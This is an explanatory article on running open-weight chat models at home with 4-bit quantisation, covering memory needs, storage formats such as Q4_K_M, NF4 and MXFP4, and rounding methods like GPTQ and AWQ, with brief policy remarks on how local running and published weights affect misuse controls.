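# Running open chat models on consumer hardware with 4-bit quantisation: accuracy, behaviour and control of misuse

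## What it takes to run a chat model on one's own computer

A chat model is a language model that answers requests in conversation. Most people use one over the internet, and it runs on a company's computers. Some developers also publish their models as files, and anyone whose computer has enough memory can download and run these open-weight models at home. Few home computers have enough memory for the published files, so people usually run a compressed version. The common compression method is quantisation, which stores each of the model's numbers in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values. Four bits allow sixteen values and shrink the model to between a quarter and a third of its original size. Running a quantised model at home raises the engineering question of how much the rounding damages the model and the policy question of what happens to misuse when no company controls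 access to the model.

### Weights, tokens and training

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2026, has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, based on the text so far. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Most of that computation is multiplication by weights (or parameters), the numbers that store whatever grammar, facts and manners the model learned in training. The "27B" in the name means that the model has 27 billion weights.

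Training sets a model's weights by hiding tokens in a large body of text, having the model predict them, and adjusting every weight slightly to make the right token more probable. This is repeated over hundreds of billions of tokens. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes training a model of 130 billion parameters at Tsinghua University on 400 billion tokens, which took 60 days on 96 servers, each with eight data-centre graphics chips. Running the finished model doesn't change the weights and requires only the computation for each new token. The same team ran theirs on four graphics cards of a kind sold for video games. Local use depends on this difference in hardware, since almost nobody who runs a large model at home could have trained it.

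The first stage of training yields a base model, which continues text. If the text is a question, the model may well add more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers turn it into a chat model with further training on far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, people write requests together with good replies, and training makes those replies more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and training pushes the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Slides from Tsinghua University show both steps between GLM-130B, a base model, and the later ChatGLM chat models.

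Safety training applies the same methods to requests that the developer wants the model to decline, with a refusal as the preferred reply. The tendency to refuse is therefore learned and spread over the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and the published weights do not include a separate filter that checks requests. Anyone who copies the weights also copies this tendency. Any change to the weights could alter it, and rounding changes nearly all the weights slightly.

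### Why memory decides what can run

Developers commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Each takes two bytes, so 27 billion weights take up 54 GB, not counting the memory the program needs to run. *Qwen3.8-27B*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and training models, puts the total at 56 GB for the 16-bit original and 17 to 19 GB for a four-bit copy. Nvidia's RTX 5090, an expensive gaming card, has 32 GB, which is enough for the copy but not the original.

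A graphics card has its own memory, which is much faster to read than the computer's main memory. This speed matters because the computer has to read the weights again for every token it generates. Zeng and colleagues ran their four-bit GLM-130B on four RTX 3090 cards. It took 0.37 seconds to process a 128-token prompt and 8.16 seconds, 22 times as long, to generate 128 new tokens. The arithmetic per token is about the same in both cases. But the tokens of a prompt are all known at the start, so the cards can process them together in one pass over the weights, whereas each new token depends on the one before it and needs its own pass. For most of the generation time, the arithmetic units were probably waiting for data.

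A slower chip with enough memory can still run the model, but it takes longer to answer. In the same tests, a server with eight A100 data-centre chips needed 4.29 seconds for the 128 new tokens, about half the time the four gaming cards took. If a chip has too little memory for the whole model, its owner must keep some of the weights in main memory, which can slow generation badly.

### Hosted services and local running

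With a hosted service, the user sends text to a provider's servers, which run the model and return the answer. The provider holds the weights and usually asks for an account. It can record what people ask, filter both prompts and answers, replace the model with another version, or block a user. The user needs only a browser and can use models far too large for any home machine.

Running a model locally puts all of this on a machine that the user controls. TWiT's *How to Run AI Models Locally on Your Mac* (2026), a guide for beginners, gives the usual reasons for doing so: prompts stay on the machine, there is no subscription or sign-up, and the model works offline after the first download. *A beginner's guide to Local AI with Inkling, Qwen, and Unsloth*, from GPU Partner, a hardware seller with an interest in the matter, adds rising prices and annoyance at providers who change their models.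 None of these reasons has to do with evading safeguards, but someone planning a fraud gets the same privacy as a lawyer with confidential files.

### How four-bit models reached home computers

Zeng and colleagues reported in October 2022 that storing GLM-130B's weights as four-bit integers (INT4) caused almost no loss of accuracy. The weights then needed about 70 GB of memory, which fits on four RTX 3090 cards of 24 GB each or eight older RTX 2080 Ti cards of 11 GB each. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 80.21% to 79.47%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it went from 44.75% to 44.80%, a negligible change.

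The result was encouraging, but it did not show that 4-bit quantisation would work on every model. The GLM-130B team attributed their success to the model's architecture, which kept its weights more tightly clustered than those of similar-sized models, so rounding changed them less. They also reported that INT4 failed on BLOOM, another open model of that size. GLM-130B was a base model, so the tests did not show how quantisation affects refusals. An outside user posting as moyix (2022) got the model running that month on two A6000 workstation cards, but waited around two minutes for a sample of text and was not sure how good the model was.

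A computer with four gaming cards is a hobbyist's machine. ChatGLM-6B, which apxml's *ChatGLM-6B* dates to 14 March 2023, came from the same group and needed only one card, mainly because it was about a twentieth of the size, at 6.2 billion parameters. It was also trained for chat, with supervised fine-tuning and human feedback after initial training on about a trillion tokens. *ChatGLM-6B-INT4*, the page published by its developer, THUDM, reports that the four-bit version runs in 6 GB of graphics memory, or in main memory on an ordinary processor. THUDM rounded the weights in the model's 28 main blocks but not in the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. Such partial rounding is common, and is one reason a "four-bit" file averages more than four bits per weight.

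Four days before that release, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, a program that ran Meta's Llama model in plain C and C++ with no other software and no graphics card. Volunteers extended it to graphics cards and to many more models, and it can also split a model between a card's memory and main memory. Its early file formats left details of each model's design in the loading program, so supporting a new kind of model often meant changing the code and breaking old files. In August 2023 the project replaced them with GGUF, which packs the weights, the vocabulary and a description of the model into a single file that users can download and open without knowing the model's design. The popular desktop programs Ollama and LM Studio run GGUF files. Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of open-weight models, hosts tens of thousands of GGUF files, and the llama.cpp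 team joined the company in February 2026.

### Who makes the copies, and how people get them

Anyone who has the original model can make a four-bit copy, and sometimes the developer does. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* announced official four-bit files for the Gemma 4 family, in GGUF and other formats. Google simulated the rounding during training so that the weights could adapt to it. Its documentation says the results perform nearly identically to the high-precision versions, though this is Google's assessment of its own product. Unsloth and other tool makers publish copies of other developers' models, rounded by their own methods.

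Volunteers are at least as quick. The post *we quantized Qwen3.8-27B and compared it with community GGUFs* describes sixteen files made on the day the model came out, ranging from 28.9 GB at eight bits to 8.5 GB at the coarsest setting, and compares them with other people's files. Expertise is also becoming less necessary. The Hugging Face page of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Qwen released on 4 December 2026, has a ready-made prompt that a visitor can paste into a coding agent to have it produce a four-bit version.

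A model's name therefore no longer identifies a single set of weights. Two people who both run "Qwen3.8-27B at four bits" may have builds made with different tools and settings, so a test of one build is only indirect evidence about the other.

Getting a build takes little effort. TWiT's guide has the reader install Ollama and type one command, which downloads a 6.6 GB Qwen 3.5 model with nine billion parameters and starts a chat. *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI* (Hunt, 2026) describes a setup that took about five minutes. GPU Partner describes a method that needs no typed commands and estimates 10 to 15 minutes, excluding the download.

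The choice of model depends on the graphics card. GPU Partner suggests Qwen3.5-9B or Gemma 4 12B for cards with 8 to 12 GB, and picks Qwen3.8-27B at four bits for a 32 GB RTX 5090. The newer Qwen4-35B-A3B is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts. Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, gives about 35 billion main parameters, of which some 3.8 billion are active for any one token. A further 20.5 billion hold a kind of lookup table for short word sequences, which largely explains why Hugging Face lists the model at 57 billion. The design reduces the reading and arithmetic for each token but not the storage, since the next token may need any of the parts, so rounding matters here as much as before. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), reports that a quantised version runs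 smoothly on a single consumer card.

### Publishing, running locally and rounding

Discussions of running chat models at home often conflate three separate acts: publishing the weights, rounding them to lower precision, and running them on a private machine. The three frequently happen together, but each also happens without the others.

Some open-weight models are too large for a home computer. MiniMax-M4, another open-weight release of December 2026, has 2.74 trillion parameters according to Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026). Even at four bits per parameter, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of forty RTX 5090 cards. Open-weight models can also be offered as hosted services. Qwen announced a hosted version of Qwen3.8-27B on the same page that offers the weights. Alibaba's larger Qwen4-Max is available only as a hosted service, Faisal reports, so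 outsiders cannot get its weights to run or quantise them.

A model can run on one's own computer at the precision in which it was released. A Mac whose processor and graphics chip share a large memory can hold Qwen3.8-27B at its full 16 bits. With enough main memory, much larger models will run as well. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes the company Axel Labs running a 748-billion-parameter model with a single RTX 4090 card at the official precision, which already mixes eight-bit and four-bit formats. Quantisation is just as useful to companies with data centres. One of Unsloth's four-bit builds targets Nvidia's B200 and B300 data-centre chips, so users of a hosted service may be talking to a quantised model without knowing it.

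Distinguishing between publishing a model, running it locally and rounding its weights makes it possible to identify which one causes a given effect. Users can retrain a model until it stops refusing because its weights were published, and they could do the same with the 16-bit original on a rented server. If no provider has a record of a conversation, that is because the model ran locally, and a 16-bit model would have left no more trace. If a copy answers differently from its original on the same settings, rounding is the likely cause, and the difference would also appear on a provider's servers. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that people could use GLM-130B for telemarketing fraud, political propaganda and harassment, but argued that releasing it would strengthen defences because outside researchers could study the model's flaws directly. Their argument concerns publication and does not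 depend on the number of bits.

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits lowers the cost of the hardware needed to run it, so many more people can run it on a computer they already own. It doesn't change the developer's decision to publish the model.

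## How a weight is stored in four bits

Four bits have sixteen possible settings, which programmers usually write as the whole numbers from 0 to 15. A language model's weights are mostly small fractions on either side of zero, such as −0.12 or 0.03. A quantised file therefore holds a whole-number code for each weight, plus a few extra numbers that the software needs to turn the codes back into fractions.

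### Rounding to the nearest of sixteen values

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. The quantising program takes a group of neighbouring weights, often 32, 64 or 128 of them, finds the smallest and the largest, and places sixteen evenly spaced values between them. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, give the formula for any number of bits. For a weight w and four bits it becomes:

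- scale: s = (max − min) / 15
- offset: z = min
- code = round((w − z) / s)
- restored value = z + s × code

The divisor is 15 because sixteen values have fifteen gaps between them. The file stores a code for every weight, but only one scale and one offset for each group.

Suppose the smallest weight in a group is −0.31 and the largest is 0.44. The scale is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05, so the available values are −0.31, −0.26, −0.21 and so on up to 0.44. A weight of −0.12 lies 0.19 above the minimum, which is 3.8 steps. The software stores it as code 4 and later restores it as −0.31 + 4 × 0.05 = −0.11. The rounding error is 0.01, and no weight in this group can be off by more than half a step, or 0.025.

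Most weights are off by less than that. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) uses a standard approximation in which the error is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a step on either side of zero. The average error is then zero, and its typical size (the root mean square) is about 0.29 of a step, or 0.014 in the example. Upward and downward errors partly cancel when the model adds up thousands of products, which helps explain why such coarse rounding works. Under the same approximation, one more bit roughly halves the step and cuts the average squared error to about a quarter.

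A symmetric variant has no offset. The program divides the largest absolute value in the group by 7 to get the scale, the codes run from −7 to 7, and the restored value is the scale times the code. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) gives the eight-bit version, which uses 127 in place of 7. Q4_0, one of llama.cpp's original formats, is also symmetric but adds the code −8.

In the example group the symmetric scale is 0.44 / 7, or about 0.063, and −0.12 is restored as −0.126. The step is a quarter wider than before because the codes also cover the stretch from −0.44 to −0.31, where this group has no weights. But the file stores no offsets, and a weight of exactly zero stays zero. The unused stretch is usually short because trained weights tend to follow a bell curve centred on zero. Dettmers and colleagues tested this on a LLaMA model with seven billion weights and rejected the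 bell curve for 7.5% of its neurons, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

### Outliers and the size of a group

If the largest weight in the group were 1.19 instead of 0.44, the range would be 1.50 and the scale 0.10, so the largest possible error would double to 0.05 for every weight in the group. By chance, −0.12 would still come back as −0.11, but a weight of 0.05 would come back as 0.09 instead of 0.04.

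Codes 8 to 14 now stand for values between 0.49 and 1.09, where the group has no weights. The outlier takes code 15 and all the other weights share codes 0 to 7, so in effect they have three bits each. The symmetric variant does worse because its scale rises to 0.17, which leaves six codes for everything except the outlier.

To limit the effect of outliers, each matrix of weights is usually divided into short groups, each with its own scale, as Dettmers and colleagues do. An outlier in a group of 64 reduces the precision of only the other 63 weights, whereas it would affect the other 4,095 if a row of 4,096 shared one scale.

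Small groups help even when no weight is unusual, because the largest weight in a small group tends to be less extreme than the largest in a big one. For weights that follow a bell curve, the one farthest from zero is typically about 2.3 standard deviations away in a group of 32 and about 3.8 in a group of 4,096. Using the larger group would make every step about 60% wider.

### Bits per weight

Scales and offsets take up space, and smaller groups mean more of them. If each group of g weights has a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, the file uses an average of 4 + 32/g bits per weight. That is 4.5 bits for groups of 64 and 5.0 for groups of 32. Groups of 8 would take 8 bits per weight, so one might as well use eight-bit codes. Dropping the offset halves the overhead, so Q4_0, which has no offset and uses groups of 32, also takes 4.5 bits. For a model with 27 billion weights, half a bit per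 weight is about 1.7 GB.

Storing the scales in fewer bits, which Dettmers and colleagues call double quantisation, reduces the memory that small groups need. Each group of 64 weights had a 32-bit scale, an overhead of half a bit per weight. They rounded the scales to eight bits and gave every 256 scales one shared 32-bit number, which cut the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256), or about 0.127 bits per weight.

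The newer K-quant formats in llama.cpp use a similar idea. The four-bit one, Q4_K, stores 256 weights in eight groups of 32. Each group has a six-bit scale and a six-bit minimum, and all 256 weights share two 16-bit numbers. These add 128 bits, or half a bit per weight. Q4_K with groups of 32 therefore takes 4.5 bits per weight, the same as the plain method with an offset and groups of 64.

### INT4, NF4, MXFP4 and NVFP4

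Formats with evenly spaced values are called INT4 because their codes are ordinary integers. Even spacing is poorly suited to weights that follow a bell curve, because most of them fall into the middle codes and the outer codes are little used.

NF4, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced, spaces its sixteen values so that each represents an equal share of the weights on a bell curve. The values, as fractions of the group's largest absolute value, are −1, −0.70, −0.53, −0.39, −0.28, −0.18, −0.09, 0, 0.08, 0.16, 0.25, 0.34, 0.44, 0.56, 0.72 and 1. The gaps grow from about 0.08 near zero to about 0.3 at the ends, so small weights are stored more accurately than large ones. In their tests on models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, average perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) was 27.4 with NF4 and 34.3 with INT4.

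MXFP4 and NVFP4 use a different set of unevenly spaced values. Each code is a floating-point number with one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, a layout called E2M1. The possible values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Zero appears twice, as +0 and −0, so the sixteen codes give only fifteen distinct values.

The two formats differ in their scales. MXFP4 is a standard of the Open Compute Project, an industry body. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) describes it as storing one eight-bit scale for each group of 32 weights, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight. That scale can only be a power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, uses groups of 16 and an eight-bit scale that can also take values between the powers of two. It uses 4.5 bits per weight, plus a negligible amount for one more scale that covers the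 whole matrix. This extra scale does not depend on Nvidia's hardware, and *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) tests a version of MXFP4 with one.

Restricting the scale to powers of two reduces accuracy. The largest weight in the first example group is 0.44, so the ideal scale is about 0.073, which maps 0.44 to 6, the top of the range. The nearest powers of two are 0.0625, which can't represent anything above 0.375, and 0.125, which turns 0.44 into 0.5 and leaves the values 6 and −6 unused. NVFP4 can get within a few per cent of 0.073. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), MXFP4 can leave 4, −4, 6 and −6 unused in this way, more than a quarter of its values. *SharQ* (2026) gives the same reason for NVFP4's finer scale.

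| Format | Values | Group size | Stored with each group | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_0 (INT4, symmetric) | 16, even | 32 | 16-bit scale | 4.5 |
| Q4_1 (INT4, with offset) | 16, even | 32 | 16-bit scale, 16-bit offset | 5.0 |
| Q4_K (INT4, with offset) | 16, even | 32 | 6-bit scale, 6-bit minimum, share of two 16-bit numbers | 4.5 |
| NF4 with double quantisation | 16, denser near zero | 64 | 8-bit scale, share of one 32-bit number | 4.13 |
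| MXFP4 | 15, denser near zero | 32 | 8-bit scale, powers of two only | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 15, denser near zero | 16 | 8-bit scale with fractional steps | 4.5 |

Uneven values don't always preserve accuracy better than even ones. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B with plain rounding of the weights alone. The INT4 copy kept 97.7% of the original's average score over four benchmarks, the NVFP4 copy 98.0% and the MXFP4 copy 95.6%. MXFP4 and NVFP4 share the same fifteen values, so the gap between them must come from the scales and the group size. *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Quantization Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that uneven values are better, but it relies partly on a plot of one layer in a small Llama model, where MXFP4 used its codes more fully than INT4 did. NF4's large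 lead over INT4 came from an average that included some very small models, so it probably overstates the benefit for a model of the size people now run at home.

### Mixed recipes and what the label leaves out

The most familiar four-bit label on downloadable GGUF files is probably Q4_K_M. It names a recipe for the whole model, which stores most weights in the Q4_K format and gives some layers more bits. The M stands for "medium". llama.cpp's *quantize*, the manual for its quantising tool, gives an average of 4.89 bits per weight for Llama 3.1 8B with Q4_K_M, and 4.67 with the smaller Q4_K_S. If the layers with more bits all used the six-bit Q6_K format, at 6.56 bits per weight, they would hold about a fifth of the weights in the Q4_K_M file.

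Kurt lists Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits per weight, which is the figure for the Q4_K format alone. His measured file is 69.4% smaller than the 16-bit original, which again works out at 4.89 bits per weight. An option called "pure" stores every matrix in the same format instead of mixing formats.

A chat model is a stack of similar blocks. Red Hat's *LLM quantization guide* (2026) counts seven large matrices in a typical block, four for attention and three for the feed-forward part. These matrices hold nearly all the weights, and quantising tools concentrate on them. The tools often keep the token table at the start and the output layer at the end at higher precision, as THUDM did with ChatGLM-6B. llama.cpp's *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*, which added K-quants, kept the output layer at five bits by convention, even in files with a lower nominal precision. Qwen's documentation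 page *llama.cpp* says a good mixture of precisions can greatly reduce rounding error while only slightly increasing the average number of bits per weight.

The figures in Debian's *llama-quantize*, a manual page for the same tool, support this. They give the size of each build of Llama 3 8B and how far its perplexity rises above the original's:

| Build | Size (GB, as listed) | Rise in perplexity |
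|---|---|---|
| Q4_0 | 4.34 | 0.47 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.37 | 0.27 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.58 | 0.18 |
| Q4_1 | 4.78 | 0.45 |

The rise for Q4_0 is more than two and a half times that for Q4_K_M, and the largest file is nearly the worst, even though "Llama 3 8B at four bits" fairly describes all four files. Bits per weight determine how much memory a build needs but are a poor guide to how much damage the rounding did.

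In small models, the parts left at higher precision can take up much of the file. Singh (2025), in *INT4 Quantization in Keras*, a guide to a machine-learning library, quantised a one-billion-weight Gemma 3 model from 32 bits to four. The file would have shrunk by nearly 88% if every weight had been converted, but it shrank by 61%, most likely because the token table stayed at full precision. The reported reduction also depends on the precision of the original weights. The llama.cpp manual compares a 4.9 GB Q4_K_M file with a 32.1 GB "original", a reduction of 85%, but that original is stored at 32 bits. Compared with the 16-bit weights that developers usually publish, the reduction is the 69% that Kurt measured.

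Other labels on download pages describe something else again. GPTQ and AWQ, for instance, are methods for choosing better codes than round-to-nearest does.

### Activations and the attention cache

Software can round a model's activations as well as its weights. Activations are the intermediate results that each layer passes on as the model processes a token. Engineers write W4A16 for four-bit weights with 16-bit activations and W4A8 for four-bit weights with eight-bit activations. W4A16, which rounds only the weights, is the usual choice for home use. Kurtić and colleagues tested W4A16 with groups of 128 weights.

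Activations are harder to round than weights. The quantising program can analyse the weights in advance, but activations depend on the user's text and exist only while the model runs. They also have more extreme outliers, with some elements up to 100 times as large as the average. With a single scale, an outlier of that size would cause nearly every other value in the group to be rounded to zero.

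The label "INT4" doesn't specify which scheme a program uses. Singh's version is W4A8, with one scale for all the weights that feed a given output instead of one for each small group. Under this scheme, perplexity on Llama 3.2 1B more than doubled, from 6.38 to 14.16, while Q4_K_M, also labelled four-bit, raised it by 0.18 on a larger Llama. Model size probably explains part of the difference, since small models generally lose more accuracy from rounding.

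The schemes overlap slightly. The formats in llama.cpp round only the weights, but Kurt notes that some of its routines briefly round activations to eight bits inside a single operation.

Some programs can also store the attention cache (or KV cache) in fewer bits. The cache holds the model's internal representation of the text so far, so that the model need not recompute it for every new token. It is not part of the downloaded file and grows with the length of the conversation. Because its compression is a separate setting, two people with identical files may get different answers if only one of them has compressed the cache.

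### What happens when the model runs

Most graphics chips can't multiply a four-bit code directly by a 16-bit activation, so the software reads the codes and scales from memory, computes the restored values as 16-bit numbers, and multiplies with those. Dettmers and colleagues therefore distinguish a storage type, such as NF4, from the 16-bit type used for computation.

If the program restored all the weights in advance, they would take up as much memory as the originals. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of llama.cpp that runs in a web browser and expands the codes during the multiplication, in the small, fast memory inside the chip. Each restored weight is kept only briefly, so the card's main memory never has to hold the full 16-bit matrix.

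Storing weights in four bits reduces memory use and data movement. The number of multiplications stays the same, and expanding the weights adds a little work. A group of 64 weights takes 128 bytes at 16 bits per weight but 36 bytes at 4.5 bits, so the chip reads less data for each new token. This speeds up generation, but processing a long prompt gets little or no faster.

Schemes that also round activations can speed up the arithmetic. Singh's W4A8 version expands the codes to eight-bit integers and multiplies them on the chip's fast eight-bit integer circuits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the RTX 5090, can multiply MXFP4 and NVFP4 numbers without expanding them first. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* puts the peak rate on the data-centre versions at four to six times that of 16-bit arithmetic. Both inputs to the multiplication must be in a low-precision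 format, so a program that keeps activations at 16 bits saves memory but doesn't get the faster arithmetic. Chips without such circuits can still run models in these formats by expanding the codes in software, as Levine and colleagues do for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model in MXFP4.

Expanding a code to 16 bits cannot restore the original weight, because the four-bit file does not store what the rounding removed. The weight that started as −0.12 enters every multiplication as −0.11. Converting the file to another four-bit format rounds the values again, which the llama.cpp manual warns can severely reduce quality compared with starting from the 16-bit or 32-bit weights.

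## Choosing the rounding to protect the model's output

The information lost in rounding can't be recovered from a four-bit file, so a quantising program has to limit the damage when it chooses the codes. The model's output depends on the sums each layer computes from its weights and inputs. Round-to-nearest keeps every weight as close as possible to its original value, but moving some weights slightly further away can make those sums more accurate.

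### Weight error and output error

Let W be a layer's weight matrix, Ŵ its rounded version, and X the layer's inputs while the model reads sample text, called the calibration data. Each column of X holds one token's activations, and the layer's output is WX. Many of the better methods try to minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², the total squared difference between the original and rounded layers' outputs, instead of the difference between W and Ŵ.

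In the example group from the previous section, the available values are 0.05 apart. Suppose the group contains the weights 0.06 and 0.16. The first can round to 0.04 or 0.09, and the second to 0.14 or 0.19. If both inputs are 1, the output before rounding is 0.22.

| Rounding | Restored weights | Output | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to nearest | 0.04 and 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Second weight up | 0.04 and 0.19 | 0.23 | +0.01 |

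Round-to-nearest lowers both weights by 0.02, and the two errors add up. Rounding the second weight up instead makes that weight less accurate, but its error cancels most of the first one. With inputs of 1 and −1, however, round-to-nearest gives exactly the right output, −0.10, and the alternative gives −0.15. The better choice depends on whether the two inputs usually have the same sign, and a program can only measure that by running text through the model.

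Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020) showed in *Up or Down?* that the choice of rounding has a large effect on the accuracy of image-recognition networks. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) describes a test on one such network, ResNet18, in which researchers rounded only the first layer to four bits, in 100 random ways. Rounding that layer's weights to the nearest value gave 52.29% accuracy, and the best random rounding beat this by more than 10%. With round-to-nearest in every layer, accuracy fell to 23.99%. Nagel and colleagues proposed AdaRound, which uses a little calibration data to learn whether to round each weight up or down. It kept the four-bit network's accuracy within 1% of the original's.

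### GPTQ: round one column, then correct the others

There are 2^4096 ways to round a row of 4,096 weights up or down, so no program can try them all. AdaRound's gradual search was also too slow for models with billions of weights, according to Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*. Their own method settles for a good approximation. It handles one layer at a time:

1. Run the calibration text through the model and record the layer's inputs X. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from randomly chosen web pages.
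2. Compute the matrix H = 2XXᵀ and its inverse, H⁻¹.
3. Round the first column of W to the nearest available values.
4. Adjust the columns that are still unrounded, to cancel as much as possible of the resulting output error.
5. Round the next column, starting from its adjusted values, and repeat until no columns are left.

The matrix XXᵀ contains everything about the inputs that matters for the squared output error. For a row of two weights with rounding errors e₁ and e₂, that error is

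e₁² Σx₁² + 2e₁e₂ Σx₁x₂ + e₂² Σx₂²

where the sums run over the tokens of the calibration text. The diagonal entries of XXᵀ, Σx₁² and Σx₂², measure how large each input tends to be. The off-diagonal entry Σx₁x₂ measures how far the two inputs move together, which determines whether errors in the two weights add up or cancel. H is the matrix of second derivatives of this error (its Hessian), so GPTQ counts as a second-order method.

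If the program has just rounded the weight w in column q to ŵ, it changes the remaining weights in that row by

−(w − ŵ) / [H⁻¹]qq × (column q of H⁻¹)

Suppose both diagonal entries of XXᵀ in the two-weight example are 1 and the off-diagonal entry is 0.8, so the inputs usually have the same sign. Rounding the first weight from 0.06 to 0.04 makes it 0.02 too low. The formula raises the second weight by 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, from 0.16 to 0.176, which rounds to 0.19. GPTQ finds this better rounding without comparing combinations. The squared output error is 0.00034, against 0.00144 for round-to-nearest.

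An older method, Optimal Brain Quantization, uses the same correction but always rounds next the remaining weight that adds the least error. Every row then has its own order and needs its own series of inverse matrices. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works almost as well on large layers. Sharing one order across all rows lets the program update the inverse once per column instead of once per weight, which cuts the number of updates by a factor of thousands on a large matrix. They also process columns in batches of 128 to suit graphics chips, and use a more stable calculation (Cholesky decomposition) because accumulated numerical errors had spoiled some layers of large models. Quantising a model with 175 billion weights took about four hours on one A100. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) identifies GPTQ with László Babai's nearest plane algorithm of 1986, which looks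 for a lattice point close to a given point.

On OPT-175B, an open-weight model from Meta, four-bit GPTQ raised perplexity only from 8.34 to 8.37. Round-to-nearest raised it to 10.54, which is worse than the 16-bit version of a 13-billion-weight model in the same family. But both methods used a single scale for each row of weights, and round-to-nearest does much better when each short group of weights has its own scale. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) tested groups of 128 weights on Llama 2 7B, which had a perplexity of 5.47 before quantisation. Round-to-nearest raised it to 5.73, and GPTQ did only slightly better at 5.69.

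On the first LLaMA model of that size, GPTQ did worse than round-to-nearest, at 6.22 against 5.96. A variant that rounds the columns with the largest inputs first, while many other columns can still be adjusted to compensate, scored 5.83. The order therefore seems to matter more than Frantar and colleagues' tests had suggested.

### AWQ: scale up the important weights

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) gives the most important weights more precision before rounding, instead of making corrections afterwards. To find out which weights those are, Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B to three bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the channels at 16 bits, where a channel is one element of a layer's input together with the column of weights that multiplies it. Keeping the channels with the largest activations reduced perplexity to 11.39, while keeping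 those with the largest weights reduced it only to 22.37.

This makes sense because a large activation magnifies any error in the weights that multiply it. However, a matrix with two precisions is awkward for graphics chips to process. AWQ avoids this by multiplying the weights of an important channel by a factor s before rounding and dividing the channel's input by s. Without rounding, the output would be unchanged, since (w × s) × (x / s) = wx. Rounding still adds about the same error to the stored weight as before, but the smaller input reduces the effect of that error by a factor of s.

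With s = 2, the program doubles the earlier weight of 0.06 to 0.12, which rounds to 0.14. Because the input is half as large, the stored 0.14 has the effect of 0.07. The error is 0.01, compared with 0.02 from rounding 0.06 directly to 0.04.

Larger factors eventually do harm because a scaled weight can become an outlier that widens the step for its whole group. When Lin and colleagues scaled the top 1% of channels in the three-bit OPT-6.7B, perplexity fell to 11.92 with a factor of 2 but only to 12.36 with a factor of 4.

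The finished method therefore gives every channel its own factor, which is the channel's average activation size in the calibration data raised to a power α between 0 and 1. The program tries 20 values of α for each layer and keeps the one that gives the smallest output error. Dividing the inputs usually takes no extra time when the model runs, because the program can build the division into the preceding operation.

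AWQ needs only an average for each channel, so it depends less on the choice of calibration text. Lin and colleagues calibrated a three-bit OPT-6.7B on medical abstracts and tested it on Enron's company emails, then did the reverse. Compared with calibration on matching text, perplexity rose by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ and by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ. The difference may well be smaller at four bits, and the test came from AWQ's own developers. *Budget-Aware Compression Pipeline for Single-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) found GPTQ ahead on perplexity and AWQ ahead on accuracy for the same 70-billion-weight model. Calibration text could also affect refusals, which perplexity doesn't measure.

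### K-quants and the importance matrix

GGUF files mostly use llama.cpp's own quantisation methods rather than GPTQ or AWQ. Kurt notes that volunteers developed these methods through code contributions and informal tests, not formal papers. The llama.cpp source file *k quants* defines formats from two to six bits. For each group of 32 weights, the four-bit version tries several combinations of scale and minimum and keeps the one with the smallest squared error, instead of taking the scale directly from the smallest and largest weights. Clipping an extreme weight slightly can be worthwhile if it makes all the others more accurate.

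This search uses only the weights unless the user supplies an importance matrix, or imatrix. According to its documentation, llama.cpp's imatrix tool makes one by running a calibration text through the model and adding up the squared activations of each channel. During quantisation, the program uses these totals to set how much each weight's squared error counts, so it chooses scales that prioritise accuracy in the channels with large activations.

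The totals are the diagonal entries of XXᵀ, the matrix that GPTQ uses. An importance matrix leaves out the off-diagonal entries, so a quantiser that relies on it can't choose the rounding so that the errors of two weights cancel. In the two-weight example, where both inputs are equally large, it would treat the weights as equally important and still round both down. But the importance matrix for a layer with 4,096 inputs has only 4,096 numbers, instead of nearly 17 million, so volunteers can easily publish the file for others to reuse.

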